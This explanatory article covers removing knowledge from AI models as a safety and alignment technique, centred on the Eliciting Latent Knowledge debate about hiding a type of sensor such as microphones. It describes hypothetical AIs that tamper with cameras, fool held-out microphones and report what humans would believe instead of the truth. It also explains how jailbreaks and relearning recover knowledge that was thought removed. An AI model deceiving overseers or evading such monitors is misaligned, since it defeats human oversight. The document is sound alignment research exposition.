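# Removing an AI's knowledge of whole categories of sensors or capabilities as an alignment technique

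## What does it mean to remove knowledge from an AI, and why would anyone do it?

Knowledge excision means making an AI model lack a body of knowledge, either by never teaching it or by removing it afterwards. Most work on AI safety tries to govern what a model does with its knowledge, whereas excision limits what the model knows. A model that never learned how to make a virus more contagious can give a terrorist little help, however cleverly the terrorist asks. Most excision research concerns dangerous subjects like this one. A stranger proposal comes from work on alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, and it involves removing knowledge of a harmless technology. If an AI didn't know that microphones exist, people could place them wherever it works and overhear things it hadn't tried to disguise.

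### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a neural network, made of simple units joined by connections, that predicts the next piece of a text. The strengths of the connections, called weights, hold whatever the model has learned. Developers set the weights through training rather than by entering facts directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of material from across the internet. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, such as radiological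 images.

AI models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving models capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as drawing those capabilities out in a form people can use. Even a little data on a subject can be enough. They recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model, could produce some basic French after training on English documents that contained occasional French phrases. Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts by comparison. Studies reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) found it slow and prone to causing made-up answers, and a model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not learn "B is A" as a result.

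A model can also get knowledge from its prompt, the text that a user or a search tool gives it. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model can use this knowledge only while the text is there. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on data from which they had filtered out texts related to biological threats. The models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Excision removes knowledge only from the weights, so an AI with a search engine still has other sources.

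### What there is to know about a microphone

An AI's knowledge of microphones has at least four layers, and some are harder to remove than others.

The most superficial layer of knowledge about microphones is the word itself, along with its abbreviations, its translations and the brand names used in its place. A simple text search finds most of these. The next layer is knowledge of the device, including how it uses a thin membrane to turn sound into an electrical signal, what it costs, its range and where people tend to put it. Removing this layer means deleting engineering manuals, shop catalogues and many spy novels.

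Knowledge of microphones also includes the principle that sound can become a signal. Sound is vibration, vibration can move an object, and people can turn that movement into something to store or send. The same principle applies to ears and to loudspeakers wired backwards, and a seismograph does much the same with tremors in the ground. A developer who wants a model to know physics and anatomy will want to keep all of this. The last kind of knowledge concerns the consequences of microphones, such as telephones, radio, recorded music, hearing aids, dictation software, wiretap warrants, eavesdropping laws, and politicians caught speaking near live microphones. These appear throughout most of what people have written about the last 150 years.

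A developer who deletes every text containing the word "microphone" leaves the principle behind microphones in place, along with many of its consequences. Deleting the word also does little to hide the sensor, because an AI that has never seen it, but expects that people may have some way of picking up sound at a distance, can behave exactly as if it knew about microphones.

### Refusal, suppression and absence

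A model could fail to explain how a microphone works for three different reasons, which are hard to tell apart from the outside.

A model that doesn't answer a question may have been taught in post-training to refuse it, and still have the knowledge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that its own refusal training and filters guard against dangerous outputs but do not change what the model has stored, so a determined attacker may talk the model past them (a "jailbreak").

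The knowledge may also be suppressed, so that the model answers as though it had never heard of the subject, rather than declining, while its weights still contain what it would need. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear, small example in a bilingual model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of fine-tuning, but for a while it could still use the content of a French passage to predict an English continuation. If the researchers put French back into the training data at that stage, the model recovered the language at once. Its internal handling of French decayed only after about a hundred steps, and relearning then became markedly harder. Testing only whether the model wrote French would have made the loss seem earlier than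 it was.

Unlearning means changing an already trained model so that it loses knowledge it has. The usual standard for judging whether the knowledge is absent is a model trained from scratch without the material. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses "true forgetting" only for a model that behaves equivalently to that one, and calls achieving this in large language models an open challenge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that only methods aiming at this standard should be called unlearning, because researchers otherwise report a refusal or a suppressed answer as if it were a deletion.

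*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal mathematically. Suppose the fact to be removed is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and imagine another world in which it was founded in 1949 and the training texts reported that date. If an unlearning procedure has removed the fact, the weights after the procedure should not differ predictably between the two worlds. Formally, *I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0, meaning that the mutual information between the treated weights *U*(*θ*) and the answer *Y* is zero, so nobody could learn anything about the answer by inspecting the weights.

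The definition covers only questions that are practically impossible to guess, so it fits arbitrary facts, such as a founding year, better than it fits technologies. The possibility of a microphone, for example, follows from facts about sound and electricity that the model is supposed to keep. Even a model trained from scratch without material about a technology might therefore not be as ignorant of it as its developers hoped.

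Test scores alone do not separate these cases. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that a low score on the removed subject can come from real forgetting, blanket refusal, guessing, or damage to the whole model. Even a score of zero can be a sign that some knowledge remains. A model that reliably ranks the correct answer last in a multiple-choice test must still have some trace of which answer is correct, and an attacker could recover that answer just by reversing the ranking.

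### Three reasons to want an ignorant model

The first and most developed purpose is to prevent misuse by people. Knowledge of virology can help someone design a vaccine or a pathogen, so removing it makes a model less useful to people who want to design pathogens. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that preventing misuse requires hard limits that hold in every context. They contrast this with aligning a model with human wishes, which requires it to weigh context and so lets attackers pass off harmful requests as educational.

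Another purpose is to limit what a misaligned model could do, meaning a model whose goals differ from those of its developers. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, suggest removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developers train it, because a misaligned model could use that knowledge to exploit the known biases of its human reviewers.

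The microphone proposal aims to make a model's reports more trustworthy. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worried about an AI that knows someone has tampered with a camera while the picture still looks fine. One response, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, is to hold back some sensors, such as microphones, that the AI never learned to predict, and to let a human check its reports against their readings. The AI might deduce that the extra sensors exist, and removing its whole concept of such a sensor is an attempt to prevent that.

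Some of these purposes require more thorough removal than others. Refusal is of some use against careless or lazy misuse, but it doesn't help with the microphone proposal, because a model that declines to discuss microphones can still take them into account in everything it does. Suppression is not obviously better, unless it keeps the knowledge out of the model's plans as well as its answers.

### Facts, domains and categories

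How much knowledge is removed matters as much as how thoroughly it is removed. Yoon and colleagues show that even a single fact is hard to delimit. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? If it must forget Stephen King, does that include his life, his novels, or the films based on them?

A domain is a whole field of study, such as virology. It is far bigger than a fact, but it has its own journals and databases, so a developer knows roughly where to look for material to remove. Its boundaries are still hard to define. Rathi and Radford wanted models that were ignorant of medicine but good at biology, so they had to decide what counted as medical.

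A category is a whole kind of thing, such as virology or microphones, rather than a single fact. Some categories are hard to isolate in text. Mentions of microphones, for example, aren't confined to a set of journals but turn up in novels, court reports and film reviews. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in choosing which texts to unlearn so that models stop reproducing particular songs and books. Choosing texts by matching words or exact strings often gave weak suppression. Choosing them with the later tests in view suppressed the targets almost completely, but damaged the models' command of other content. A technology that people mention in passing everywhere is presumably even harder to isolate than a single book.

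### How researchers measure ignorance

Almost every experiment uses a forget set, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, which contains the knowledge to be kept. In Rathi and Radford's work, the forget set includes medical text and the retain set includes biology. A good result is poor performance on the forget set and near-normal performance on the retain set, particularly on the parts closely related to what was removed.

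The usual raw measure of how poorly a model predicts a text is its loss, but a given rise in loss means different things in different subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore convert loss into a compute ratio. They train a baseline model on everything and record its loss on, say, virology papers throughout the run. The compute ratio is the fraction of that run the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss on the same papers. If the full run took 100,000 steps, and the tested model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 50,000, its ratio on virology is 0.5. A ratio of 1.0 means the tested model matches the finished baseline.

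The ideal score on a forget set is zero, but even models that never saw the subject score well above that. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories sorted by topic. A model whose training data included stories about alien encounters scored 0.99 on that topic. It scored 0.65 on stories about deadlines, which it had never seen, because predicting them mostly takes ordinary English, which it had learned from the other stories. A forget-set score therefore has to be compared with the score of a model that never had the data. In this case, 0.65 does not mean that two-thirds of the knowledge about deadlines survived.

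Rathi and Radford report a similar measure, the "compute slowdown", which is roughly the inverse of that ratio, so a tenfold slowdown corresponds to a ratio of about 0.1. Both measures compare a model with a baseline of its own scale, which can be misleading. Roland and colleagues caution that a bigger model may fall further behind its baseline on a removed subject and still be better at it than a smaller model. Both measures are also based on predicting text, which is not the same as carrying out a task in a laboratory.

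Researchers use a relearning test to tell whether knowledge is suppressed or absent. They briefly train the model on the removed subject and check whether the knowledge returns faster than it could be learned from scratch. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this reasoning, since models in that study learned facts they already partly held faster than facts that were essentially absent. Roland and colleagues fine-tune on about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the forget set and then compute the ratio again. After this fine-tuning, a model treated with one unlearning method that had looked successful returned most of the way to the baseline. A model trained on filtered data did not, although the researchers expect that more training on the subject would partly restore the knowledge.

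Deeb and Roger identified a weakness in this test. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether a model is recovering the knowledge quickly or slowly, and the retraining may simply be teaching the subject again. To fix this, they split the removed facts into two independent groups, retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. If the model recovers facts it wasn't retaught, those facts must have been in the weights all along. This works for dates of historical events, but it is much less clear how to divide knowledge of microphones into independent halves.

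### The price of ignorance

Some apparent successes at removing knowledge make an AI harmless only by ruining its general abilities, which also makes it useless. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models that had lost hazardous knowledge but kept their general abilities regained a good deal of that knowledge under a relearning test, up to 30 percentage points of accuracy with one method. Other models barely recovered any and so looked robust, but their general behaviour had collapsed, and they could no longer learn much of anything from the test. A score for how much knowledge a model has forgotten therefore means little without a score for how much general ability it has retained.

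The severity of the trade-off depends on entanglement, or how closely the knowledge to be removed is tied to the knowledge to be kept. A niche programming language is probably not very entangled with a model's other knowledge. Virology is more entangled because it shares vocabulary and methods with the rest of biology. Microphones may be more entangled than either. The principle behind them is taught in school physics, and a model that also lost its knowledge of telephones, radio and recording studios would struggle to follow an ordinary newspaper. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

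## Where did the idea of hiding a type of sensor come from?

The idea came out of the debate that followed *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, a problem they called ELK. Excision entered the debate as a two-sentence suggestion in a comment thread. Earlier proposals, which used extra sensors to find out whether a diamond was still in its vault, help explain its purpose.

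### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery, that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the AI took those actions. People watch predicted videos and say which ones look good. Another model learns to imitate their verdicts, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good verdict.

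Some of these action sequences are far too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or fix a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The predicted video would look just as good as a video of a safe diamond, so the search might choose that sequence. But the predictor must in some sense register the difference, because it could hardly forecast what a blocked camera will show without accounting for the blockage.

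The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor, so Christiano and colleagues add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires examples with correct answers, which people can supply only for simple cases. For instance, they might let a weak AI run the vault, because its attempts at tampering would be clumsy enough for anyone to spot. They hope that a reporter trained on easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

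At least two reporters would pass that training. John Maxwell, a participant in the debate, wrote them as D1(A, S1) and H1(A, S1), where A is the sequence of actions and S1 is the readings from the known sensor, here the camera. D1, the "direct translator", puts the predictor's own picture of the room into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, D1 finds the points that the diamond occupies and reports whether they lie inside the vault or a robber's bag. H1, the "human simulator", works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that instead.

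If people label a thousand easy cases correctly, D1 and H1 both match every label, D1 because the answers are true and H1 because people believe them. Their loss is identical, so the data doesn't favour D1. If people got even one label wrong, the data would favour H1, which copies the mistake. With correct labels, the two would give different answers only on a plan that fools people, where D1 would report that the diamond is gone and H1 would report that it is safe. An AI that searched for plans that H1 reports as safe would again have a reason to tamper with the camera.

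Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce H1. They work by a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any consistent scenario in which it fails, however unlikely. This standard is strict enough that a proposal can lose the game and still be useful in practice. It is also why they aren't satisfied with adding more cameras. They think many independent sensors are a sensible precaution but might stop working against a sophisticated enough AI, and they dislike the prospect of installing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

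### A sensor that the AI never learned to predict

Maxwell's answer was a held-out sensor, here called S2. The AI never learns to predict S2, and people see its readings before they answer questions about the vault. If a thief steals the diamond while the camera shows a still photograph, a held-out microphone may pick up the footsteps. Machine-learning researchers similarly keep some data out of training so they can test a model on examples it hasn't adapted to.

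Paul Christiano wrote the Alignment Research Center's list of counterexamples, and his answer to the held-out sensor was a better human simulator. Let H2(A, S1, S2) stand for what a person would believe after seeing the actions, the camera footage and the readings from S2. The reporter doesn't receive S2, but it can estimate what S2 will show from the things it does receive. Call that estimate P(A, S1). A new reporter is then available:

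H1′(A, S1) = H2(A, S1, P(A, S1))

H1′ predicts what the extra sensor would record, then reports what an imagined person would conclude from that prediction and the camera footage. It needs the same inputs as D1. If the predictions are good and the people who label the training cases are right, it also gives the same answers as D1 in training, so the loss can't separate them any better than before.

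This defeats the held-out sensor, because H1′ now approves a plan if the predicted microphone recording is as reassuring as the predicted video. The AI might choose a plan in which the thief wears soft shoes, or one that plays silence into the microphone. The AI still knows about S2, even though S2 was kept out of its training targets.

H1′ has to predict two sensors rather than one, but Christiano thought this might add little complexity, so training could still find it. The AI may notice the microphone in the room, or infer it from a record of what the owner has done. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can still predict what that sensor would show and include this in the imagined person's evidence. To do so, the AI must know what kinds of sensor people might have, which is the knowledge excision would later target.

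Maxwell replied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post that the operators control the AI's data, so the AI is unlikely to plan around S2 in particular if all of its data dates from before they installed S2 and none of it describes what they did. That seems right, but H1′ requires only a general expectation that people who guard diamonds own microphones, and leaving one purchase out of the records doesn't remove that expectation.

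Maxwell also suggested a way to remove any incentive to fool S2. The operators train a function F2(A, S1, S2) on cases where only S2 reveals the right answer, so that it learns to rely on S2 above everything else. When choosing plans, they replace the S2 input with a fixed, uneventful recording. Silencing the microphone then gives a plan no advantage, because the function receives the same recording either way. Maxwell called the scheme half-baked. It also stops the microphone from helping the AI choose between plans, so the microphone can only raise the alarm once a bad plan is under way.

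### Sensors that exist only as descriptions

Maxwell's other proposal was to ask the AI about sensors that nobody has installed. The owner places real sensors at random and trains a model, Predict+, to infer a sensor's reading from its description. The owner can then describe any number of imagined sensors throughout the vault and check their predicted readings for signs of trouble.

Christiano worried that Predict+ could learn to predict the wrong thing. Every sensor described in its training data was actually built, so the data fits both a model that predicts what the described sensor would show and a model that predicts which reading appears beside the description in the dataset. These predictions differ when the sensor doesn't exist. A model that understands the world well will have learned that there is no camera in the north corner. Given a description of one, it may treat the description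 as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset and predict accordingly. Christiano found it quite plausible that this would be the most natural behaviour, since the intended answer requires reasoning about an impossible situation, which the model never had to do in training.

Excision does not solve a further problem. If the AI would find and disable any sensor, then an extra camera, had it existed, would have shown a doctored picture. Predict+ might correctly predict that doctored picture.

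In the Alignment Research Center's thread, Maxwell replied that a failure of this kind would probably be obvious, because the model might return static, whereas a human simulator returns a plausible falsehood. Maxwell also suggested arranging the training data so that the intended behaviour scores best. The operators would film the vault with no microphone in it, then mount a microphone, film the room again and record the sound. They would then train the model to predict that recording from the first film. A model that treats the absent microphone as present would do better than one that expects nothing from it.

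For sensors that nobody can build, Maxwell suggested staging scenes and making up the readings. In one example, a person walks into the vault, looks at three boxes, hesitates and opens box Y. The data includes a reading from an imaginary telepathic sensor, timed just before the person moves, showing that they intend to open box Y. In another, a person shows the camera the nine of hearts and lays it face down on a pack of cards, and the data includes a reading from an imaginary X-ray sensor showing that the top card is the nine of hearts.

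The problem is that the people who stage the scene also write the readings. The reply in the thread, evidently Christiano's, pointed out that the model might learn to predict whatever process produced its training data. If people wrote the readings, the model could learn to predict what people would write, including their mistakes. Asking what an ideal sensor would show was therefore much the same problem as asking what was really happening.

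Maxwell's filmed vault comes closer to a solution because the recording is real. But a model that knows how common microphones are and how easily people can splice data can plausibly explain a mismatch between the recording and the film as splicing. Maxwell saw this and suggested also removing the model's knowledge of splicing, or training a classifier to spot doctored sequences and improving the fakes until the classifier could no longer tell them from real ones.

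### Removing a real type of sensor

The excision proposal appears near the end of the same comment. The operators choose an existing type of sensor and remove it from the AI's knowledge. They then describe to the AI in ordinary language how the sensor works, give it other readings from the surroundings, and ask it to predict what a physical sensor of that type records. Maxwell credited the idea to Romeo Stevens.

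Hiding a real sensor addresses the difficulty with staged readings. When the AI predicts what an ordinary camera will show, the correct answer is a real recording, but the AI knows that cameras exist and so gets no practice with hypothetical sensors. When it predicts the output of a telepathic sensor, it has to treat the sensor as hypothetical, but someone has to make up the "correct" answer. If the AI's knowledge of microphones has been removed, it has to treat a microphone as hypothetical too, but the recording is real. The recording can contain things that nobody in the building knew about, so a human simulator that guessed what the operators would write down would often be wrong.

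Suppose a developer has somehow produced an otherwise capable AI with no notion of a microphone. The owner mounts microphones on the vault's walls. In each training episode, the AI receives the camera footage, readings from the thermometers and door locks, and a description of a device on the wall with a thin disc that moving air pushes back and forth. The device records the disc's position many thousands of times a second. The AI has to predict the resulting string of numbers, and the training algorithm corrects its prediction against the real one.

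The AI's first predictions will be poor, but they improve as it connects the numbers with events in the room, including events the camera misses. A drill on the far side of the wall, for example, changes the numbers without changing the footage. The AI therefore does best if it works out everything happening in and around the vault and then calculates what the disc would do. The developer hopes to teach it this habit.

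The owner then describes a device nobody could build, such as an invisible, untouchable camera hovering above the pedestal. The AI is considering a plan that covers the real lens with a photograph while a thief takes the diamond. If the habit carries over, the predicted picture from the imaginary camera shows an empty pedestal, and the owner rejects the plan.

However, the habit might not carry over, because the training itself gradually removes the AI's ignorance. After enough recordings that match footsteps and slamming doors in fine detail, the AI has excellent evidence that the disc on the wall is real. It might then reasonably conclude that this owner describes unfamiliar devices that turn out to exist, which would be useless for an invisible camera.

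### Would an ignorant model assume the worst?

Christiano accepted that excision was a substantive change to the earlier proposals, but thought it relied on a slightly different assumption. On his reading, a model that knows too little about what humans can do has to "err on the side of assuming they know everything" (from the comment in the Alignment Research Center's thread).

Hiding a type of sensor could help because the human simulator H1′ relies on the AI knowing roughly what sensors people have. The AI uses this to fill in P, the estimate of what the extra sensors show. Without that knowledge, it still has to assume something about what the owner can find out. If it assumes too little, it will get training answers wrong. If it assumes that the owner can find out everything, it will report what a fully informed person would believe, which is the truth. Its answers would then match D1's,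 which is good enough for the owner even though the AI is still simulating a person.

In the microphone case, the owner now listens to the recordings before answering questions about each episode. The reporter has only the actions and the camera footage, and training pushes it to match the owner's answers. In one episode the footage shows a quiet room, but the owner hears a drill behind the wall and answers that somebody is breaking in. H1, which simulates a person with only the footage, answers that nobody is breaking in, and training penalises it. D1 gets the answer right, and so does a simulator that assumes the owner knows everything.

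Unfortunately, a simulator that assumes the owner finds out about anything that vibrates the air also gets it right. It has in effect inferred the microphone's existence from the pattern of the owner's answers. If a thief silently takes the diamond while hidden behind a photograph, this simulator reports that the diamond is safe, whereas the simulator that assumes the owner knows everything reports that it is gone.

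Which simulator the reporter would have learned depends partly on whether the training data included silent thefts. If it did and the owner missed them, the owner's labels were wrong, and the data favours the simulator that expects people to notice only noisy events. If the developer left silent thefts out, the labels fit both simulators equally well, and the developer has the same problem as with D1 and H1. Ignorance would help only if it made the narrower assumption harder for training to find, and it isn't obvious why it would, since "people notice noisy things" is not a difficult idea.

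Christiano's version of the objection allows for a more careful model, which could assume that people may know anything a physically possible device could detect. This conservative bound on human knowledge covers a microphone unknown to the model but excludes the invisible, untouchable camera. The model could therefore do well on every test that used the removed sensor without having to assume that people know everything.

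A model that adopted this bound would still be much safer than one that considered only the camera. It would gain nothing from doctoring the footage, or even the footage and the sound, unless its plan also left no trace that any possible instrument could find. Christiano did describe such a plan, in which an army of tiny machines takes the room apart and replaces its contents with replicas so convincing that a replica egg would make the right noise when cracked. This counterexample is valid in a game where the breaker needs only one consistent scenario, but no vault owner today needs to worry about a thief that capable. In practice, it is uncertain whether a model would adopt the generous bound or the narrow one about noise, and the thread contains no evidence either way.

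According to the same reply, removing an intelligent model's knowledge of a whole kind of sensor would probably harm its performance, and removed sensors would still look different to the model from invented ones. These objections apply even if ignorance makes a model cautious.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ELK proposals. It received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes totaling $274,000, according to *ELK prize results*. *ELK prize results* lists Maxwell among the people who proposed training a reporter to be useful to another AI, which is a separate idea from excision. The Center noted that most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

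### The impossibility theorem of 2026

For several years, the argument about human simulators rested on scenarios like these. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proving that no training method that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training.

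A causal influence diagram represents the agent's surroundings as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and further nodes for the agent's decision and its reward. Developers can observe some of the variables, and the rest are latent. The reward can't depend directly on a latent variable, since nobody can check it. An answer is truthful if it matches the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely. For a capable enough agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so developers who reward true answers also reward honesty, as long as they can tell which answers are true.

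The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the evaluator, meaning whoever or whatever marks the answers, marks every answer correctly in training but would make a mistake in at least one situation outside it. The second is that, for all the developers know, the training method might produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. Given these assumptions, the method may produce an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator would think, instead of an honest agent.

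The proof compares two reward functions, U and Ũ. U equals 1 when the agent's answer D matches the truth Y, and Ũ equals 1 when D matches the evaluator's opinion E. The evaluator is never wrong in training, so E = Y in every training case, and the same behaviour is best under both functions. Outside training there is a case where E and Y differ, and there an agent that pursues Ũ gives the evaluator's false answer. But that agent behaved perfectly in training, so an indifferent method cannot exclude it.

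Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly. The AI then meets code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, and its training hasn't determined whether it will report the fault or the engineer's opinion. The problem is worse if the engineer makes errors in training that the AI can learn to predict. Under some further technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally in training is then a simulator.

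The formal setting is simplified. Every question is about the value of a variable, the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes, and the agent and the developers divide the world into the same set of variables. An honest answer would be harder to define if an AI's concepts didn't match human ones, and Friedl and colleagues leave that case to later work.

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss excision, and different parts of the scheme relate to the theorem in different ways. The microphone itself is a better tool for the evaluator. They give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus but which nobody had knowingly seen until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. A microphone likewise makes some hidden facts observable, so the owner is right more often and a simulator has fewer predictable errors to learn. The theorem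 still applies, though, because it requires only one situation where the owner would be wrong, such as a silent theft.

Training Predict+ on microphone recordings involves no human opinions, so the theorem about evaluators doesn't strictly apply to it, but a more general lemma in the same work does. Suppose two goals call for the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. A method that may output any agent that performs optimally in training may then output one that pursues the wrong goal. "Predict what the device would show" and "predict what the dataset contains" could be two such goals, because they lead to the same predictions for every real microphone.

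Removing the AI's knowledge of microphones changes the model before feedback starts, so its advocates could deny that training favours neither the honest agent nor the simulator. If a model that knew nothing of human sensors could not easily become a simulator, training would favour the honest agent, and the theorem would not apply. Christiano's reading of the proposal, that ignorance makes a model overestimate people, amounts to such a claim. Friedl and colleagues have neither refuted that claim nor given any reason to believe it.

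An AI without the concept of a microphone also breaks the assumption that the agent and its developers share the same variables. The mismatch doesn't last long, because predicting the recordings soon gives the AI a variable for the device, under whatever name. Friedl and colleagues also draw on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent able to act optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. An AI whose reward depended on what the microphones picked up would presumably have to learn how they behaved to perform that well. So the AI is likely to become less ignorant of them as it gets better at the task.

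The theorem is about whether training is certain to produce an honest agent, and it doesn't estimate how often training would fail. A method that produced an honest agent 99 times out of 100 would still count as one that may produce a simulator. Excision could conceivably improve those odds without guaranteeing an honest agent, but that depends on how real models behave after part of their knowledge is removed.

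## What other kinds of ignorance have been proposed for AI systems?

Ignorance of a type of sensor is a small gap compared with some that people have proposed for AI systems. The largest would leave an AI ignorant of the entire modern world, and the smallest covers little more than the details of how developers train and test it. Some proposals need the ignorance to last only while people are testing the AI.

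### A world without computers

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Alignment Forum contributor Jacob Cannell proposed that developers raise AIs inside simulated low-tech worlds. The first of these "simboxes" might be text adventures run by a language model, and later ones might look like Minecraft or a realistic fantasy world. The AIs would grow up cooperating and competing with other agents to survive, and would never come across a computer or have the concepts of computation and simulation. Cannell had earlier suggested, in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, creating AIs that believe they are human and are rational to believe it.

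This ignorance should make the AIs easier to contain, but Cannell cared more about making the test reliable. An AI that knows it is in a simulation might behave well only because somebody is watching. In a simbox, magic replaces technology, with spells equivalent to nuclear weapons or nanotechnology, so an AI can acquire the power to save its world or destroy it. The developers watch how it uses that power. If they consider the AI risky, they let little more than its score out of the simulation.

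Cannell thought religion was a bigger problem than escape. An AI that expects a god to judge its conduct after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so developers would learn little from its kindness. They would have to write a religion without such a judge, or one whose gods care about something other than kindness. Cannell pointed to the Aztecs, who reserved a paradise for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases.

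The main objection is cost. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Blog post review* (2022), saw promise in the idea but doubted that developers could afford realistic enough simulations. A simulated village might expose many kinds of psychopathy, but testing how an AI treats outsiders would require a bigger society. A world with few resources might also make an AI less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell's answer was to simulate only what the agents are observing, as video games do, so that the computation needed depends mostly on the number of agents, not the size of the world. If developers need N training runs to perfect a design, they could do all of them in simboxes and add one final run outside. Bayesian Investor still thought the approach would most likely fail, either because simboxes would cost too much to be competitive or because developers would release AIs without enough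 testing.

Some critics also expected an intelligent agent to notice that its world was fake, for instance because its stock markets behaved oddly. Bayesian Investor found this far-fetched, since people can't spot a fake stock market unless they have studied real ones. An AI in a simbox has nothing to compare its world with, which is an advantage over removing only knowledge of microphones, since that leaves many clues.

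The gap can be this complete only because the AI knows nothing about our world, which also makes it useless here. Cannell accepted this because a simbox tests a design, not an individual AI. The AI that people eventually use comes from a final training run in the real world, so it isn't ignorant of that world. The tests are therefore useful only if the same design develops similar values when trained on very different data. Commenters objected that developers would simply train on the internet, as the developers of today's leading models did, and Cannell replied that momentum in the wrong direction was no argument against changing course.

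### An AI that knows only its job

A less drastic option is to let an AI know about the real world, but only the part its task requires. One version came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. The worry was that an AI with a narrow task might find a solution outside the task's domain. For example, an AI meant to get good readings from a machine might alter the sensor, and one meant to please users might manipulate them. Rules against this are hard to write, so the workshop proposed stopping the AI from learning much about anything outside its domain.

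The method adds a second network, the censor, trained to extract outside knowledge from the first network's internal activity. Ordinary training would adjust the first network to make this extraction easier, so the developers reverse the sign of that adjustment, and the first network learns to erase whatever the censor was detecting. To avoid crippling the AI, they erase only knowledge beyond that of a simpler model they already consider safe. For example, an AI that plays text adventures could understand human psychology as well as some ordinary language model does, but no better.

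A commenter objected that unless the censor has a precise definition of what lies outside the domain, the AI will settle on the best solution the censor doesn't cover. The proposal's defender agreed that it wouldn't hold against an extremely capable system, and said it only makes learning about outside affairs less rewarding.

Another commenter thought that a list of permitted knowledge would be far more reliable than a list of forbidden knowledge. Developers would start with a censor strong enough to erase everything the AI knows, then prevent the censor from erasing information relevant to the permitted subject. They would still have to define that subject with examples, which might imply a domain that is too small or too large.

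Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, used the same distinction when he argued that language models should know only what they need to know. He calls limiting a model this way "scoping". Passive scoping works from a permitted list, for instance by training a model only on carefully chosen data or compressing it to keep only the abilities its job requires. Active scoping removes particular abilities. Casper's main reason for scoping is that developers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. A model limited to a permitted list may lack the knowledge required for dangers nobody has thought of, which a forbidden list can't cover.

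A permitted list has the opposite weakness, because the developer has to foresee everything the model will need. That is easy for a chess program and close to impossible for a general assistant. Many of the models Casper had in mind would still have broad abilities. For example, he wanted a model scoped against bioterrorism to fail questions about making pathogens, even after jailbreaks or a little fine-tuning, but still pass a school biology exam. The developer of a model this general almost has to use a forbidden list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering training data seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, so each entry on that list probably needs to cover a broad domain.

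An AI can also combine permitted knowledge into something that isn't on the list. Some systems that learn to translate between languages A and B, and between B and C, can translate between A and C without training on that pair. The commenter who favoured permitted lists suggested testing whether a censor could block translation between A and C. The permitted list for an AI that guards a vault could cover locks, diamonds, video and basic physics, and its developers wouldn't need to search every novel for mentions of microphones. But if the AI has to predict microphone recordings, the list must include the physics of sound, from which it might deduce that microphones could exist.

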